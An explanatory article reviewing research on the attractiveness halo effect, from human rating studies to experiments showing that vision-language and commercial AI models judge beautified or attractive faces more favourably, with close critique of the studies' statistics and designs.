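# The attractiveness halo in vision-language models and trust in AI-generated faces

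## What is the attractiveness halo, and what does a trustworthiness rating measure?

The attractiveness halo effect is the tendency to credit attractive people with good traits that their looks do not show, such as honesty or intelligence. Psychologists have studied it since the early 1970s, mostly by showing volunteers photographs of faces and asking what the people in them are like. Researchers can now ask the same questions of AI models that take in photographs and answer questions about them. Other AI models produce photorealistic pictures of people who do not exist, and in several experiments volunteers have rated these faces as more trustworthy than photographs of real people. Researchers in both areas rely on rating methods from the older work on human judges, so the strengths and faults of those methods carry over.

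The halo is one form of attractiveness bias, which is any difference in a judgement that comes from how attractive a face is. This bias does not always favour attractive people. Participants in *Facial Attractiveness and Helping Behavior Beliefs* expected little help from unattractive people because they thought them both unable and unmotivated to give it. They also expected little help from attractive people, but only because they thought them unwilling.

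### From yearbook photographs to real acquaintances

The effect's slogan comes from *What is beautiful is good*, which Dion, Berscheid and Walster published in 1972. They showed university students college yearbook photographs that other judges had sorted into attractive, average-looking and unattractive. The students rated each person on a series of personality traits, which together formed an index of social desirability, and guessed how that person's life would turn out, for instance in marriage and at work. They credited the attractive people with better characters and better prospects, whether or not the judge and the person pictured were of the same sex. The sample was small, with 60 people according to *Dion et al. (1972)*, an unsigned set of study notes on the experiment.

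A student who sees only a photograph must judge by the face or guess, so Langlois, Kalakanis and colleagues (2000), in *Maxims or Myths of Beauty*, asked whether the effect persists once people have met. They ran 11 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. For judgements, they included only studies in which the judges had dealt with the person or knew them in some role, as teachers know their pupils. They reported differences as *d*, the gap between the attractive and unattractive groups in standard deviations. For judgements of adults, *d* was 0.50, which means that about 62% of attractive adults and 38% of unattractive ones were judged better than the average person. For children, *d* was 1.11, which is very large by the standards of social science. People also treated attractive adults better, giving them more attention, help and reward (*d* = 0.54), and this advantage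 was not detectably smaller when people knew each other well.

The attractiveness halo could not exist unless people broadly agreed on who is attractive. Langlois and colleagues reported agreement of 0.90 within cultures and 0.94 across them, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Those figures are for ratings averaged across a whole panel. Mean agreement between two adult raters from the same culture was only 0.47. Almost every number in research on faces is an average of this kind, and a stable average can hide a good deal of disagreement between individuals.

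The pooled studies share a weakness with the yearbook photographs: they compared different people, who may really have differed in more than looks. Attractive adults had more success at work (*d* = 0.76) and slightly better social skills (*d* = 0.20), so a colleague who thinks them socially adept may be partly right. Years of kind treatment may have made them so, but Langlois and colleagues could not establish whether the treatment or the skills came first. Intelligence is a clearer case because attractive and unattractive adults barely differed in measured intelligence and academic performance (*d* = 0.07), so real differences can explain little of a sizeable gap in how intelligent they *seem*.

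### Moral traits

Older evidence gave less support for a halo effect on moral traits such as honesty and trustworthiness. According to Macmillan's textbook section *14.3 Physical Attractiveness*, people in Western cultures see beautiful people as happier, warmer and more intelligent than average-looking ones, but not as more honest or more concerned for others.

Christoph Klebl and colleagues returned to the question in 2021 with two studies of a total of 1,254 people. According to Kara-Yakoubian's *Attractiveness biases attributions of moral character, study finds* (2022), each participant saw six faces, either all attractive or all unattractive, from the Chicago Face Database, a research collection of standardised portraits. Each face appeared twice, once with a moral trait such as "fair" and once with a non-moral one such as "organized", and participants rated how likely the person was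 to have each trait. They ascribed more good traits of both kinds to the attractive faces, and the gap was wider for the moral ones. Moral words also tend to be warm, which might have explained the result. Klebl's team therefore chose new traits for the second study and matched the moral and non-moral sets on warmth, and the gap was still wider for moral traits.

The contrast between the faces was extreme. Earlier raters had given the attractive ones an average score of 4.90 out of 7 and the unattractive ones 1.77, so the result is weak evidence about the small differences in looks that separate most people. All the participants were American. Researchers also disagree about how looks affect moral judgement. In an interview for PsyPost's *The beautiful is moral stereotype may be an illusion*, the psychologist Konrad Bocian argued that how much people like someone plays the central role. This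 is a smaller objection than the article's title suggests, because looks still affect moral judgement indirectly if a pretty face makes people like its owner and liking makes them think well of the owner's morals.

### The same person, with and without a beauty filter

Experimenters can avoid the problem of comparing different people by changing one person's looks and keeping everything else the same. Earlier experimenters did this with make-up, on very few faces and with mixed results. In *What is beautiful is still good*, Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) used a beauty filter, software that smooths the skin and reshapes the eyes, nose, chin, cheekbones and lips.

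The researchers picked portraits of 462 people with neutral expressions, 300 from the Chicago Face Database and 162 from FACES, which added the older people missing from the first collection. The selection was balanced by sex and ranged from the least to the most attractive. They used a popular selfie app to beautify every portrait, for a total of 924 images. They then recruited 2,748 adults online and showed each of them ten different people, five in original portraits and five in beautified ones, without mentioning the filter. Participants rated attractiveness, intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness on 7-point scales. The researchers planned for at least 25 raters per image and got about 30 on average. For the main comparisons, they used the median rating of each image.

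The filter raised attractiveness scores for 96.1% of the people and did not change the scores of the other 18. The mean rose from 3.57 to 5.01, and the least attractive faces gained most. Scores for intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness also rose overall, although some faces scored lower on one or more of these traits. Trustworthiness showed the weakest shift of the four, with a test statistic about half that for intelligence and just over a quarter of that for sociability.

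Gulati and colleagues also measured how closely each trait followed attractiveness from face to face. They fitted a straight line,

trait score = β₀ + β₁ × attractiveness score + error,

once to the original portraits and once to the beautified ones. The slope β₁ is the number of points by which the trait score rises, on average, for each extra point of attractiveness. R² is the share of the variation in the trait that attractiveness accounts for.

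| Trait | Slope, original | Slope, beautified | R², original | R², beautified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.327 | 0.036 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.181 | 0.069 |
| Sociability | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.363 | 0.321 |
| Happiness | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.261 | 0.186 |

All eight slopes are positive and statistically significant, so the halo appears for every trait, with or without the filter. It weakened most for intelligence, where the slope fell by more than half and the share of variation explained by attractiveness fell from a third to almost none. Trustworthiness is harder to interpret because its R² dropped by about 60% while its slope hardly changed. Part of that drop may have occurred because the filter narrowed the range of attractiveness, leaving less variation for attractiveness to explain.

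The team's explanation is saturation, meaning that past a certain level, extra attractiveness does little to raise ratings of other traits. As evidence, the 79 people who already scored 5 or more for attractiveness before the filter showed no significant gain in perceived intelligence or trustworthiness after it, though they still gained in perceived sociability and happiness. Gulati told Dolan (2025), in *Filtered faces, filtered judgments*, that moving from 5 to 6 in attractiveness added less perceived intelligence than moving from 2 to 3, and that sociability had no such limit. The claim about sociability goes further than the published figures. Among the original portraits, the slope for intelligence was 77% flatter in the more attractive half than in the less attractive half, but the slope for sociability was also 60% flatter. All the traits level off to some degree, some more strongly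 than others.

Raters found the women's faces more attractive than the men's but rated the men as more intelligent, especially after beautification. A stereotype about women apparently outweighed any benefit from the attractiveness halo. Ethnicity made no significant difference to attractiveness ratings, but this result deserves some caution. Raters were asked to compare each person with others of the same race and gender, which could have evened out group differences in the ratings.

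The filter also made people look almost six years younger on average and made the women look more feminine, so attractiveness may not explain all of the increase in scores. The raters were mostly white residents of Britain and the United States, which limits how far the results generalize. They were asked only about desirable traits, so the study could not detect the link between good looks and vanity or materialism that earlier experiments had found. Still, the study compared more people with beautified versions of themselves than any earlier one had, and it gives good evidence that changing only a person's appearance can make them seem more intelligent and trustworthy.

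### What the trustworthiness score stands for

A trustworthiness rating is a score, usually from 1 to 7, for how trustworthy a face looks. Gulati and colleagues asked participants "How trustworthy is this person?", told them to go with their gut feeling, and assured them that there were no right or wrong answers. This procedure doesn't measure whether the person keeps promises or repays loans. Psychologists who study first impressions generally find that raters agree fairly well on which faces look trustworthy but that their scores predict behaviour poorly, though researchers still argue over whether a faint link exists. The beauty filter gives one reason to expect a faint link at most, because it raised people's scores but could not have changed their conduct. An AI-generated face belongs to nobody, so there is no conduct to predict. Rating a face also involves no risk, so someone who gives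 a person a 6 might still refuse to lend them money.

### Average faces and the kinds of AI model

Averageness is how close a face is to the mathematical average of many faces, which researchers can compute by aligning the features in a set of portraits and blending them. Rhodes's review, *The Evolutionary Psychology of Facial Beauty*, concluded that averageness is attractive in male and female faces and across cultures. Averageness may also explain why people trust synthetic faces.

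A synthetic face is a photorealistic face of a person who does not exist, made by an image generator, an AI model that produces pictures, usually from a written prompt. The first such faces came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), such as StyleGAN2. A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other. One produces images and the other classifies images as generated or real, and training continues until the second can no longer reliably tell the difference. Diffusion models, which came later, learn to remove random noise from pictures. To make a new picture, they start from pure noise and remove it step by step, usually guided by a text prompt.

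A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Many papers call it a multimodal large language model, or MLLM. It converts the picture into numbers that a language model can process together with the words of a question, so a user can show it a portrait and ask how intelligent or honest the person seems. The 924 portraits from the filter study are well suited to such questions because they already have human ratings, and Gulati went on to test seven VLMs in the doctoral thesis *Judging Books by Their Cover*.

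## Do vision-language models judge attractive faces more favourably?

In the most detailed test so far, vision-language models usually judged attractive faces more favourably. In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) showed seven models the same people with and without a beauty filter and asked the models to choose between two descriptions. For almost every trait tested, the models chose the flattering description more often for the beautified face. The size of the effect is less clear, because the headline figures count how many kinds of question showed a difference, not how large it was. The cause is also uncertain, since a beauty filter changes more than attractiveness.

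### Seven models and 91 pairs of answers

The seven models were Gemma 3, Phi 3.5, DeepSeek-VL2, Molmo, Qwen2-VL, Pixtral and LLaVA 1.5, all open models that anyone can download and run. They have between 4 and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which makes them small compared with the models behind the best-known commercial chatbots. The researchers kept the default settings to imitate a user with no special expertise.

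Gulati and colleagues showed each model the 924 portraits from the earlier filter study, one at a time, with a question that had two possible answers. They assembled 91 pairs of answers, which they call scenarios. Of these, 39 were about jobs, 41 were about traits and hobbies, and 11 were about circumstances such as wealth or religion. In every pair they marked one answer as the "stereotyped choice".

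Only 33 of the pairs can reveal a halo, because they set a clearly positive trait against a clearly negative one, such as trustworthy against untrustworthy. In these pairs, the positive trait was always the stereotyped choice. The other 58 pairs can reveal an attractiveness bias, but not whether it is favourable. For example, if a model chooses "doctor" over "nurse" more often when shown the beautified face, attractiveness has affected its answer, but neither answer is clearly more favourable.

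The researchers looked for traits likely to show a bias. For some of the pairs, they started from a list of 374 words compiled for an earlier study of bias in VLMs. They kept the words closest to a cluster of terms such as "attractive" and "beautiful", or to a cluster such as "unattractive" and "ugly", and had GPT-4 supply the opposites. They included "untrustworthy" because it was one of the words closest to the "ugly" cluster. This is a sensible way to look for a bias, but the share of pairs showing one is probably higher than it would be for traits picked at random.

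A typical prompt began "Make your best estimate", followed by "Is the person in the picture (a) confident or (b) insecure", and ended with an instruction to respond only with (a) or (b). Language models often favour an option because of its position or its letter, so the researchers put each question in four ways, varying the order of the traits and the order of the letters in the closing instruction. A model that always answered "(a)" would choose "confident" in two versions and "insecure" in the other two, whatever the face, so the experiment would correctly show no attractiveness bias.

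Each version was run three times with different random seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices a model makes while generating text. That gave 12 answers per picture for each scenario and model, and a total of 91 × 924 × 4 × 3 × 7 = 7,063,056 prompts. This total overstates the size of the experiment because the pictures showed only 462 different people, and asking about the same portrait 12 times doesn't show how a model would treat somebody else.

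### From twelve answers to a test of significance

The researchers condensed the 12 answers into what they call an order-invariant score, written φ. It is the share of the answers that match the stereotyped choice:

φ = number of stereotyped answers ÷ 12

In an invented example, 6 of a model's 12 answers about a woman's original portrait describe her as trustworthy, compared with 9 of its 12 answers about the beautified one. The filter has raised her score from 0.50 to 0.75, a gain of 25 percentage points. One woman's gain could be due to chance, so the researchers compared the scores of all 462 original portraits with those of all 462 beautified ones.

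Gulati and colleagues did this with the Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares the ranks of the scores. For each model and scenario, all 924 scores are ranked from 1 (lowest) to 924 (highest), with tied scores sharing the average of their positions. If the filter made no difference, the original and beautified portraits would each have an average rank close to 462.5. The further apart the two averages are, the larger the test statistic, H. A large H corresponds to a small *p*-value, the probability of a gap at least that wide if the filter had no effect. They counted a difference as significant when *p* was below 0.01, which for two groups means an H above about 6.63.

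With this many pictures, 6.63 is a low bar. For two groups of 462, and leaving ties aside, the standard formula reduces to

H = 3d² ÷ 925,

where *d* is the gap between the two average ranks. A gap of about 45 places out of 924 is therefore enough. Put another way, take one beautified and one original portrait at random. If the beautified one has the higher score about 55% of the time, instead of the 50% expected by chance, the result is significant. Ties, which are common when a score can take only 13 values, lower the bar a little further.

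### Which answers changed

On average across the seven models, the difference between original and beautified faces was significant in 83.8% of the scenarios. The share varied with the kind of question.

| Kind of scenario | Pairs | Example | Share significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative trait | 33 | Trustworthy or untrustworthy | 92.6% |
| Job in which looks help | 8 | Model or makeup artist | 91.1% |
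| Geography | 4 | Immigrant or local | 89.3% |
| Wealth | 5 | Rich or poor | 85.7% |
| Job stereotyped by race | 12 | Cleaner or security guard | 79.8% |
| Job stereotyped by gender | 19 | Doctor or nurse | 73.7% |
| Other trait or hobby | 8 | Geek or jock | 71.4% |
| Education or religion | 2 | Educated or uneducated | 64.3% |

A high share is unsurprising for jobs in which looks help, and it isn't obviously a fault. A stranger's looks are a fair clue if someone must guess whether they are a fashion model or a makeup artist. But all seven vision-language models also answered differently for beautified faces when asked whether someone was ambitious or lazy, which looks don't indicate.

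DeepSeek-VL2 had the highest share of scenarios with significant results, at 90.1%, and Phi 3.5 had the lowest, at 79.1%. Both are among the three smallest models, so size doesn't explain the spread.

Testing seven models on the 33 pairs of positive and negative traits gave 231 results. Of these, 214 were significant, and in 210 of those the beautified faces received the positive trait more often. In the other four, the originals received it more often, by 2 to 4 percentage points. DeepSeek-VL2 called beautified faces obedient, peaceful and honest less often than the originals, and Qwen2-VL called them peaceful less often. Pixtral favoured the beautified faces on all 33 pairs.

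The paper's abstract gives 86.2% for all scenarios and 94.8% for the trait pairs, higher than the 83.8% and 92.6% in the results. Neither the conference paper nor its extended version explains the difference, but the abstract's figures probably reflect a looser threshold. At the more common cut-off of *p* < 0.05, H has to exceed only 3.84, and a recount of the 231 published H values gives 219 significant results, or 94.8%. The results section also mentions 30 significant trait pairs for Qwen2-VL, which is the number at 0.05, whereas there are 29 at 0.01. The 86.2% can't be checked in the same way because the researchers didn't publish the H values for the other scenarios. The lower figures are safer to cite because they match the paper's stated threshold.

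### How far the answers moved

The 92.6% is the share of scenarios with a statistically significant difference, regardless of the difference's size. For example, when Phi 3.5 had to say whether a person was accepting or racist, its average score was 0.99 for the original faces and 1.00 for the beautified ones. That difference of about 0.01 has a *p*-value below 0.001, so it counts towards the 92.6% as much as a difference of 0.40 would.

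Gulati and colleagues also list the average scores for every positive-or-negative pair in an appendix. The table gives four of these pairs, with scores for the original faces first and the beautified faces second.

| Model | Scenarios significant | Trustworthy, not untrustworthy | Honest, not sleazy | Friendly, not hostile | Confident, not insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 89.0% | 0.48 → 0.79 | 0.67 → 0.72 | 0.60 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.69 |
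| Phi 3.5 | 79.1% | 0.46 → 0.61 | 0.83 → 0.90 | 0.59 → 0.85 | 0.43 → 0.90 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 90.1% | 0.72 → 0.80 | 0.84 → 0.82 | 0.74 → 0.89 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| Molmo | 80.2% | 0.66 → 0.76 | 0.62 → 0.63 | 0.43 → 0.68 | 0.54 → 0.81 |
| Qwen2-VL | 81.3% | 0.64 → 0.78 | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.61 → 0.77 | 0.40 → 0.69 |
| Pixtral | 86.8% | 0.67 → 0.87 | 0.79 → 0.90 | 0.52 → 0.75 | 0.42 → 0.82 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 80.2% | 0.76 → 0.93 | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.68 → 0.88 | 0.39 → 0.84 |
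| Average | 83.8% | 0.63 → 0.79 | 0.77 → 0.81 | 0.60 → 0.80 | 0.45 → 0.80 |

If the scores are read loosely as percentages of faces, the models on average called 63% of the original faces trustworthy and 79% of the beautified ones. This 16-point difference is substantial, but the rise ranged from 8 points in DeepSeek-VL2 to 31 in Gemma 3. DeepSeek-VL2 had the smallest rise even though it had the largest number of significant scenarios. Phi 3.5 had the fewest significant scenarios but the largest shift in confidence, at 47 points.

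The same caution applies when the researchers say that attractiveness has about as much influence as gender, age or race. They mainly compare the shares of scenarios in which each trait had a significant effect, and their tests for age and race used fewer pictures, which makes a real difference harder to detect.

Judgements of honesty changed much less than judgements of trustworthiness, by 4 points on average, and the change was not significant in Molmo or Qwen2-VL. This is odd, since the two words mean nearly the same thing. Part of the reason may be that most models already called the original faces honest around 80% of the time, which left little room for an increase. The choice of opposing words probably mattered too. "Untrustworthy" is simply the opposite of "trustworthy", but "sleazy", the alternative to "honest", suggests a particular sort of person, and a model could reject it for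 reasons that have little to do with honesty. Whether VLMs appear to find attractive people more moral therefore depends on which pair of words is used.

The filter made people seem warmer to the models, although none of the pairs tests kindness by name. "Friendly", which is close in meaning, rose by about 21 points on average. "Loving" rose by 15 points against "cold" and 16 against "hateful", while "gentle" rose by only 8 against "harsh".

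None of the experiment's 33 positive-or-negative pairs contrasts an intelligent person with an unintelligent one. The word "intelligent" appears only in "intelligent or possessive", which the researchers included because of its link to gender stereotypes, and the appendix gives no scores for that pair. The closest substitutes are "professional" against "amateur", which rose by about 30 points, and "creative" against "unimaginative", which rose by about 24, but neither trait is the same as intelligence. The experiment gives good evidence that these models rate beautified people as more confident, but much weaker evidence that they rate them as more intelligent.

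Three traits can be roughly compared between the models and people. The models' scores for "happy" and "outgoing" each rose by about 21 points, and their scores for "trustworthy" rose by 16. Trustworthiness also shifted less than the other two traits among the human volunteers. However, the volunteers gave ratings while the models chose between two words, so the results don't show whether the halo is stronger in people or in the models.

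### Whether chance or the choice of test explains the result

Running many tests produces some false positives. At a threshold of 0.01, a model with no attractiveness bias would show a significant difference in about one of its 91 scenarios, and the seven models together would show about six. The researchers found 534. They corrected for multiple testing in their comparisons between demographic groups but not in these main results. The usual method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here raises the required H to about 15. Of the 214 significant results for the trait pairs, 206 remain significant after this correction.

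The choice of test is a more interesting weakness. Every original portrait has a beautified version, but the Kruskal-Wallis test treats the 924 pictures as independent. For the earlier study of human raters, Gulati and colleagues used a paired test, which compares each person's scores before and after the filter. If one person's score rises from 0.25 to 0.33 and another's from 0.75 to 0.83, both have gained one answer in twelve. A paired test would detect a consistent gain like this across hundreds of people, but the large gap between the two people can easily hide it when all the pictures are ranked together.

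Ignoring the pairs therefore tends to hide real differences and is unlikely to have created false ones, as long as a face that scores high before the filter also tends to score high after it. If anything, the published shares are probably too low. The bigger problem is that readers can't tell how the change varied from person to person. An average rise of 16 points could mean that nearly everyone gained a little, or that a minority gained a lot while some people lost out. Counting how many of the 462 people gained and how many lost would show which happened.

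Some of the traits also fit poorly with the idea of a halo because they are at least partly visible in a photograph, such as whether somebody is neat or sloppy, or chic or outdated, and moods such as happy, calm and disgusted. Leaving out the seven pairs that most plainly describe grooming or mood removes 49 of the 231 tests, but the proportion that significantly favour the beautified face stays at 91% (166 of the remaining 182).

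### Whether the models react to attractiveness

The beauty filter is the best part of the design because it keeps the person the same in both pictures, but it is also the most debatable. Gulati and colleagues claim that "the only difference between them is attractiveness". Their own evidence doesn't support this, since the filter also made people look younger and women look more feminine. They later suggest that looking younger could explain why some of the models' age biases were weaker for beautified faces.

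Apparent age matters here because the models' answers also differed by age group in 69% of scenarios. A model that was unaffected by beauty but strongly affected by age would therefore answer differently after the filter in many cases. Another possible cause is smooth, even skin, which can suggest good health or a retouched studio portrait. The resemblance to a studio portrait might explain some of the large shift from "amateur" to "professional", since a model could be responding to the quality of the photograph.

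Facial expression could also matter. Everyone in the portraits has a neutral face, but most of the models called most of the original faces sad. With the filter, the share of faces labelled "happy" rose from 20% to 44% for Gemma 3, from 20% to 49% for DeepSeek-VL2, and from 5% to 30% for LLaVA 1.5. The filter may make a neutral face look slightly more cheerful by reshaping the eyes and lips, and a cheerful face may seem friendlier and more trustworthy for reasons unrelated to beauty. The halo itself could equally explain the rise in "happy" labels.

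The researchers could check their results using the human attractiveness ratings that come with every portrait. Their measure of bias currently uses only the division into original and beautified pictures. If a model saw only the original portraits and still called the people whom humans find attractive more trustworthy, the filter could not be responsible. However, this test would compare different people, who may differ in other ways. Agreement between the two methods would be much more convincing than either alone. Testing a second filter would also help, because all the results depend on the particular changes that one app makes to a face.

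A person who sends one of these models a beautified selfie will tend to get a more favourable description than with an untouched one, whether the reason is beauty, youth or smooth skin. But the reason matters for the broader claim that the models favour people who are attractive without any filter. The experiment makes that claim plausible, but the claim is still an inference from edited pictures.

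### What a forced choice measures

The models were not allowed to answer "cannot tell". That is the right answer to nearly all of these questions, because a photograph of a neutral face does not show whether someone is ambitious or lazy. The models had two options and were told to make a best estimate, so the experiment measures which option a model picks when forced to guess. A model could show a large halo here and still answer "cannot tell" if that were allowed.

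Gulati and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave two replies. The first is that neutral answers would add noise and make the bias harder to measure. The second is that people use these general-purpose models every day and expect an answer, so any bias will show up whether or not the developers designed the models for such questions.

The practical reply is sound. If a model answered "cannot tell" for every face, the researchers wouldn't learn which way it leans when a user insists on a verdict. The reply about everyday use is only partly convincing. Some users do demand a choice, for example when they ask a model to sort profile pictures into two groups. Others ask open questions, and for them the frequency of refusals matters as much as the direction of the guesses. The experiment doesn't show how often a model would give a biased answer if it were free to refuse. Adding a third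 option to even a small part of the experiment would have given a rough estimate.

The researchers also used the same prompt wording throughout, changing only the order of the options. They acknowledge this and leave other phrasings for future work. A prompt that said nothing about a best estimate, or one that told the model to ignore appearance, might well produce smaller shifts.

The researchers used only models that they could run themselves, partly because the licences forbid sending the portraits to models that run on a company's servers, such as GPT-4. They add that GPT-4's safeguards often stop it from answering when the picture shows a single face.

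## Do commercial models and other test designs show the same effect?

There is less evidence on commercial models than on open ones, but most of it suggests the same effect. In one study, ChatGPT credited attractive people with other good traits, and in another, four commercial models ranked faces by attractiveness much as people do. However, the strongest part of the seven-model experiment showed models the same person with and without a beauty filter, and nobody appears to have repeated this on a commercial model.

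The main obstacle to testing commercial models is legal, because the two collections that supplied the filter portraits don't allow researchers to send them to a company's servers. Gulati and colleagues attribute this restriction to concerns about privacy and data protection.

The psychologist Robin Kramer did show ChatGPT portraits from one of those collections, the Chicago Face Database. Dolan reported in *ChatGPT’s social trait judgments align with human impressions, study finds* (2025) that Kramer realised only after finishing the research that uploading a picture can count as sharing it with a third party, which the terms of some image sets forbid. Other researchers have avoided this problem by using synthetic faces or photographs with a more permissive licence.

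### ChatGPT's choices between faces

In *Comparing ChatGPT with human judgements of social traits from face photographs*, Kramer (2025) began with pairs of faces in which people had rated one face very high and the other very low on attractiveness, dominance or trustworthiness. ChatGPT had to say which person showed more of that trait. According to Dolan, it agreed with the human ratings in more than 85% of the 360 pairs, and in nearly all of the attractiveness pairs. Agreement was lower for trustworthiness and dominance, especially when the two faces had closer ratings. Most pairs of strangers differ less than these pairs did, so 85% is probably too high for everyday comparisons.

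Kramer then asked ChatGPT to rate the attractiveness of 40 White faces, one at a time, from 1 to 7, and compared the scores with those of 63 people. ChatGPT's scores correlated with the average human score at about 0.52, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. When it rated the same faces a second time, its two sets of scores correlated at 0.64, compared with an average of 0.74 for people who repeated the task. A single ChatGPT rating of a face is therefore rather noisy.

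The halo test came last. Kramer took pairs in which ChatGPT had already called one face more attractive and asked which person looked more intelligent, more sociable or more confident. Kramer reports that it judged the more attractive faces higher on all three traits. The only figure in Dolan's account is harder to interpret: in 92.5% of comparisons, ChatGPT picked the more attractive face for *at least one* of the three. If ChatGPT had answered each question by tossing a coin, it would have done so in

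1 − (1/2)³ = 87.5%

of the pairs. On that reading the halo is barely visible. The coin-toss figure falls towards 50% if the three answers tend to go together, as they may well do, and then 92.5% would be impressive. Dolan may also have worded the result loosely, and the figure may cover every single choice, which would make the halo very strong. The 92.5% should not be quoted as the size of the effect without settling which of these is right.

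The comparison also involved different people, so something other than attractiveness may have driven the choices. Gürkan, Njoki and Suchow (2025), in *Replicating Human Social Perception in Generative AI*, describe a well-established account in which people judge faces mainly on dominance and on valence, which covers qualities such as trustworthiness and warmth. A face that makes a good general impression could score well on both attractiveness and sociability without either causing the other. Kramer's portraits all had neutral expressions, grey T-shirts and white backgrounds, which removes the more obvious alternative explanations but leaves differences in age, skin and face shape.

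*Generative AI Exhibits the Attractiveness Halo Effect* (Yonemitsu and Imano, 2026), a poster for a psychology convention in Barcelona, also reports that AI consistently rated attractive faces higher on traits such as intelligence, trustworthiness and sociability. It adds very little evidence, because its three-sentence abstract omits the number of faces and the size of the difference. The abstract also doesn't name the model, so a reader can't tell whether it was a commercial one.

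### How commercial models score attractiveness

The largest comparison of commercial models with people covers only attractiveness. In *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder*, Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues (2026) asked GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to rate the faces in 102 photographs of real people. The photographs came from an openly licensed set and already had ratings from 2,513 people. The scale ran from 1 ("much less attractive than average") to 7 ("much more attractive than average").

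The researchers sent each face in a separate request, so that a model could not compare it with earlier ones. They also dealt with the noise that Kramer had found. If *r* is the correlation between a model's scores on two runs through the faces, the reliability of an average over *k* runs is

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

They chose *k* for each model so that this was at least 0.95. Six runs were enough for GPT and Claude, but Grok needed 41 because its answers varied so much from run to run.

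| Rater | Mean score | Standard deviation | Reliability of one run | Runs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.02 | 1.57 | not measured | 1 |
| GPT-5.3 | 4.41 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.53 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.69 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5.21 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 41 |

The models ranked the faces in roughly the same order as people did. The rank correlation with the average human score was about 0.75 for GPT, Claude and Gemini, and 0.58 for Grok. A typical person's ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the average of everyone else's. Three of the models therefore came closer to the human consensus than most people did, but the comparison favored the models. Each person rated each face once, while the models' ratings were averaged, which reduces random error and raises correlations.

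Agreement on the scores themselves was poor. All four models scored the faces higher than people did, by 1.4 to 2.2 points on average, and used a narrower range. None gave the lowest score, and only Grok gave the highest. Some of the difference in range arises because the human scores came from 2,513 people who used the scale differently, while each model is a single rater. The models also scored male and female faces more alike. Other things being equal, people scored male faces 0.65 points below female ones, whereas the models' gap was about 0.1 to 0.2.

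Grandas and colleagues conclude that the models "overrate" beauty. That is fair if human ratings are the standard, but the midpoint of the scale, 4, means average, and GPT, Claude and Gemini all gave ratings closer to it than the human volunteers did. The volunteers rated the typical face well below average. The researchers suggest several causes, including training that rewards agreeable answers and training images that mostly look worse than a well-lit portrait. They acknowledge that they tested none of these.

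All five researchers work for Qoves, which sells personalised beauty advice and funded the study. Four of them hold shares in the company. A finding that free chatbots flatter their users suits Qoves commercially, because it sells its own assessments. However, the team registered its plan in advance, used public photographs and published its analysis scripts, so others can check the result. The preprint has not yet passed peer review.

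The rankings show that these four models respond in some way to whatever makes faces attractive. That is necessary for a halo but doesn't demonstrate one, because a model could rank 102 faces exactly as people do and still give them all the same score for honesty. Testing Claude or Gemini for a halo would also require asking them to rate honesty and checking whether the ratings rise with attractiveness. Kramer asked that kind of question, but only of ChatGPT and only about different people.

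### Changing one visible feature at a time

Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026), in *StylisticBias*, treated attractiveness as a set of visible features and wanted to know which ones influence a model. They used one image generator to make 500 synthetic faces, varied by age, sex, ethnicity and body type. With a second one they made about 50 versions of each face, changing one feature at a time, such as the glasses, hairstyle or clothes. From the resulting 25,000 or so pictures, they discarded edits that were too subtle or made little sense, which left 34 kinds of edit and 15,726 pictures.

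Six models then answered 25 questions about each picture, such as whether the person was honest or fraudulent. All six were open models, so the experiment tests a different design but not commercial products. As in the seven-model experiment, the researchers gave each question two possible answers, asked each model the question 12 times, and measured how much each edit changed the share of favourable answers.

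Like the beauty filter, these edits keep the person the same. If a model rates a woman as competent in a business suit and incompetent in torn clothes, the reason can't be her bone structure, age or ethnicity, because those are the same in both pictures. Kramer's pairs don't rule out such explanations. The editing method depends on the image generator changing only what it was told to change. The researchers checked 90% of the pictures for this by eye, and 98% of those passed.

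Averaged over all the questions, changes of clothing had the largest effect, raising the share of favourable answers by about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for facial hair, 3.7 for make-up and 3.5 for glasses. Individual styles had larger effects. Worn or distressed clothing typically shifted answers by about 17 points, and formal business wear by 12. However, the clothing edits required full-body pictures, while the originals showed only the head and shoulders. The wider view may account for part of the effect, since even plain casual clothes raised the scores by 2 points for young people and 10 for elderly people.

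Kolli and colleagues stress that about 15 features produced nearly 80% of the total movement. If all 34 kinds of edit had mattered equally, any 15 would have produced 44%, so the influence is concentrated, though in more than a handful of features.

Attractiveness was only one of the 25 questions ("attractive" or "unattractive"), not one of the edits. A few edits resemble parts of a beauty filter. Adding acne lowered the share of favourable answers by 6.5 points for young faces and 3.8 for elderly ones, and red lipstick raised it by 7.1 and 5.9. Those averages include the questions about attractiveness and style, so they don't show that clear skin makes a person seem more honest.

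The results for individual questions give less support for a halo. The edits raised "stylish" by about 24 points on average and "wealthy" by about 11. The published averages imply that these two questions account for nearly all of the net rise, and that gains and losses on the other 23 roughly cancel out. "Honest", "loyal" and "trustworthy" barely changed.

This seems to conflict with the beauty-filter experiment, in which "trustworthy" rose substantially. But the filter nearly always made a face more attractive, whereas most of the edits in *StylisticBias* did not change the face, and some made the person look worse. A direct test would check whether the edits that most often turned "unattractive" into "attractive" also turned "untrustworthy" into "trustworthy". The images and code are public, so other researchers could run it.

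Among the unedited faces, age and body type affected the models' answers more than sex or ethnicity did, and the models judged elderly and obese people less favourably. This strengthens the suspicion that the beauty filter works partly by making people look younger.

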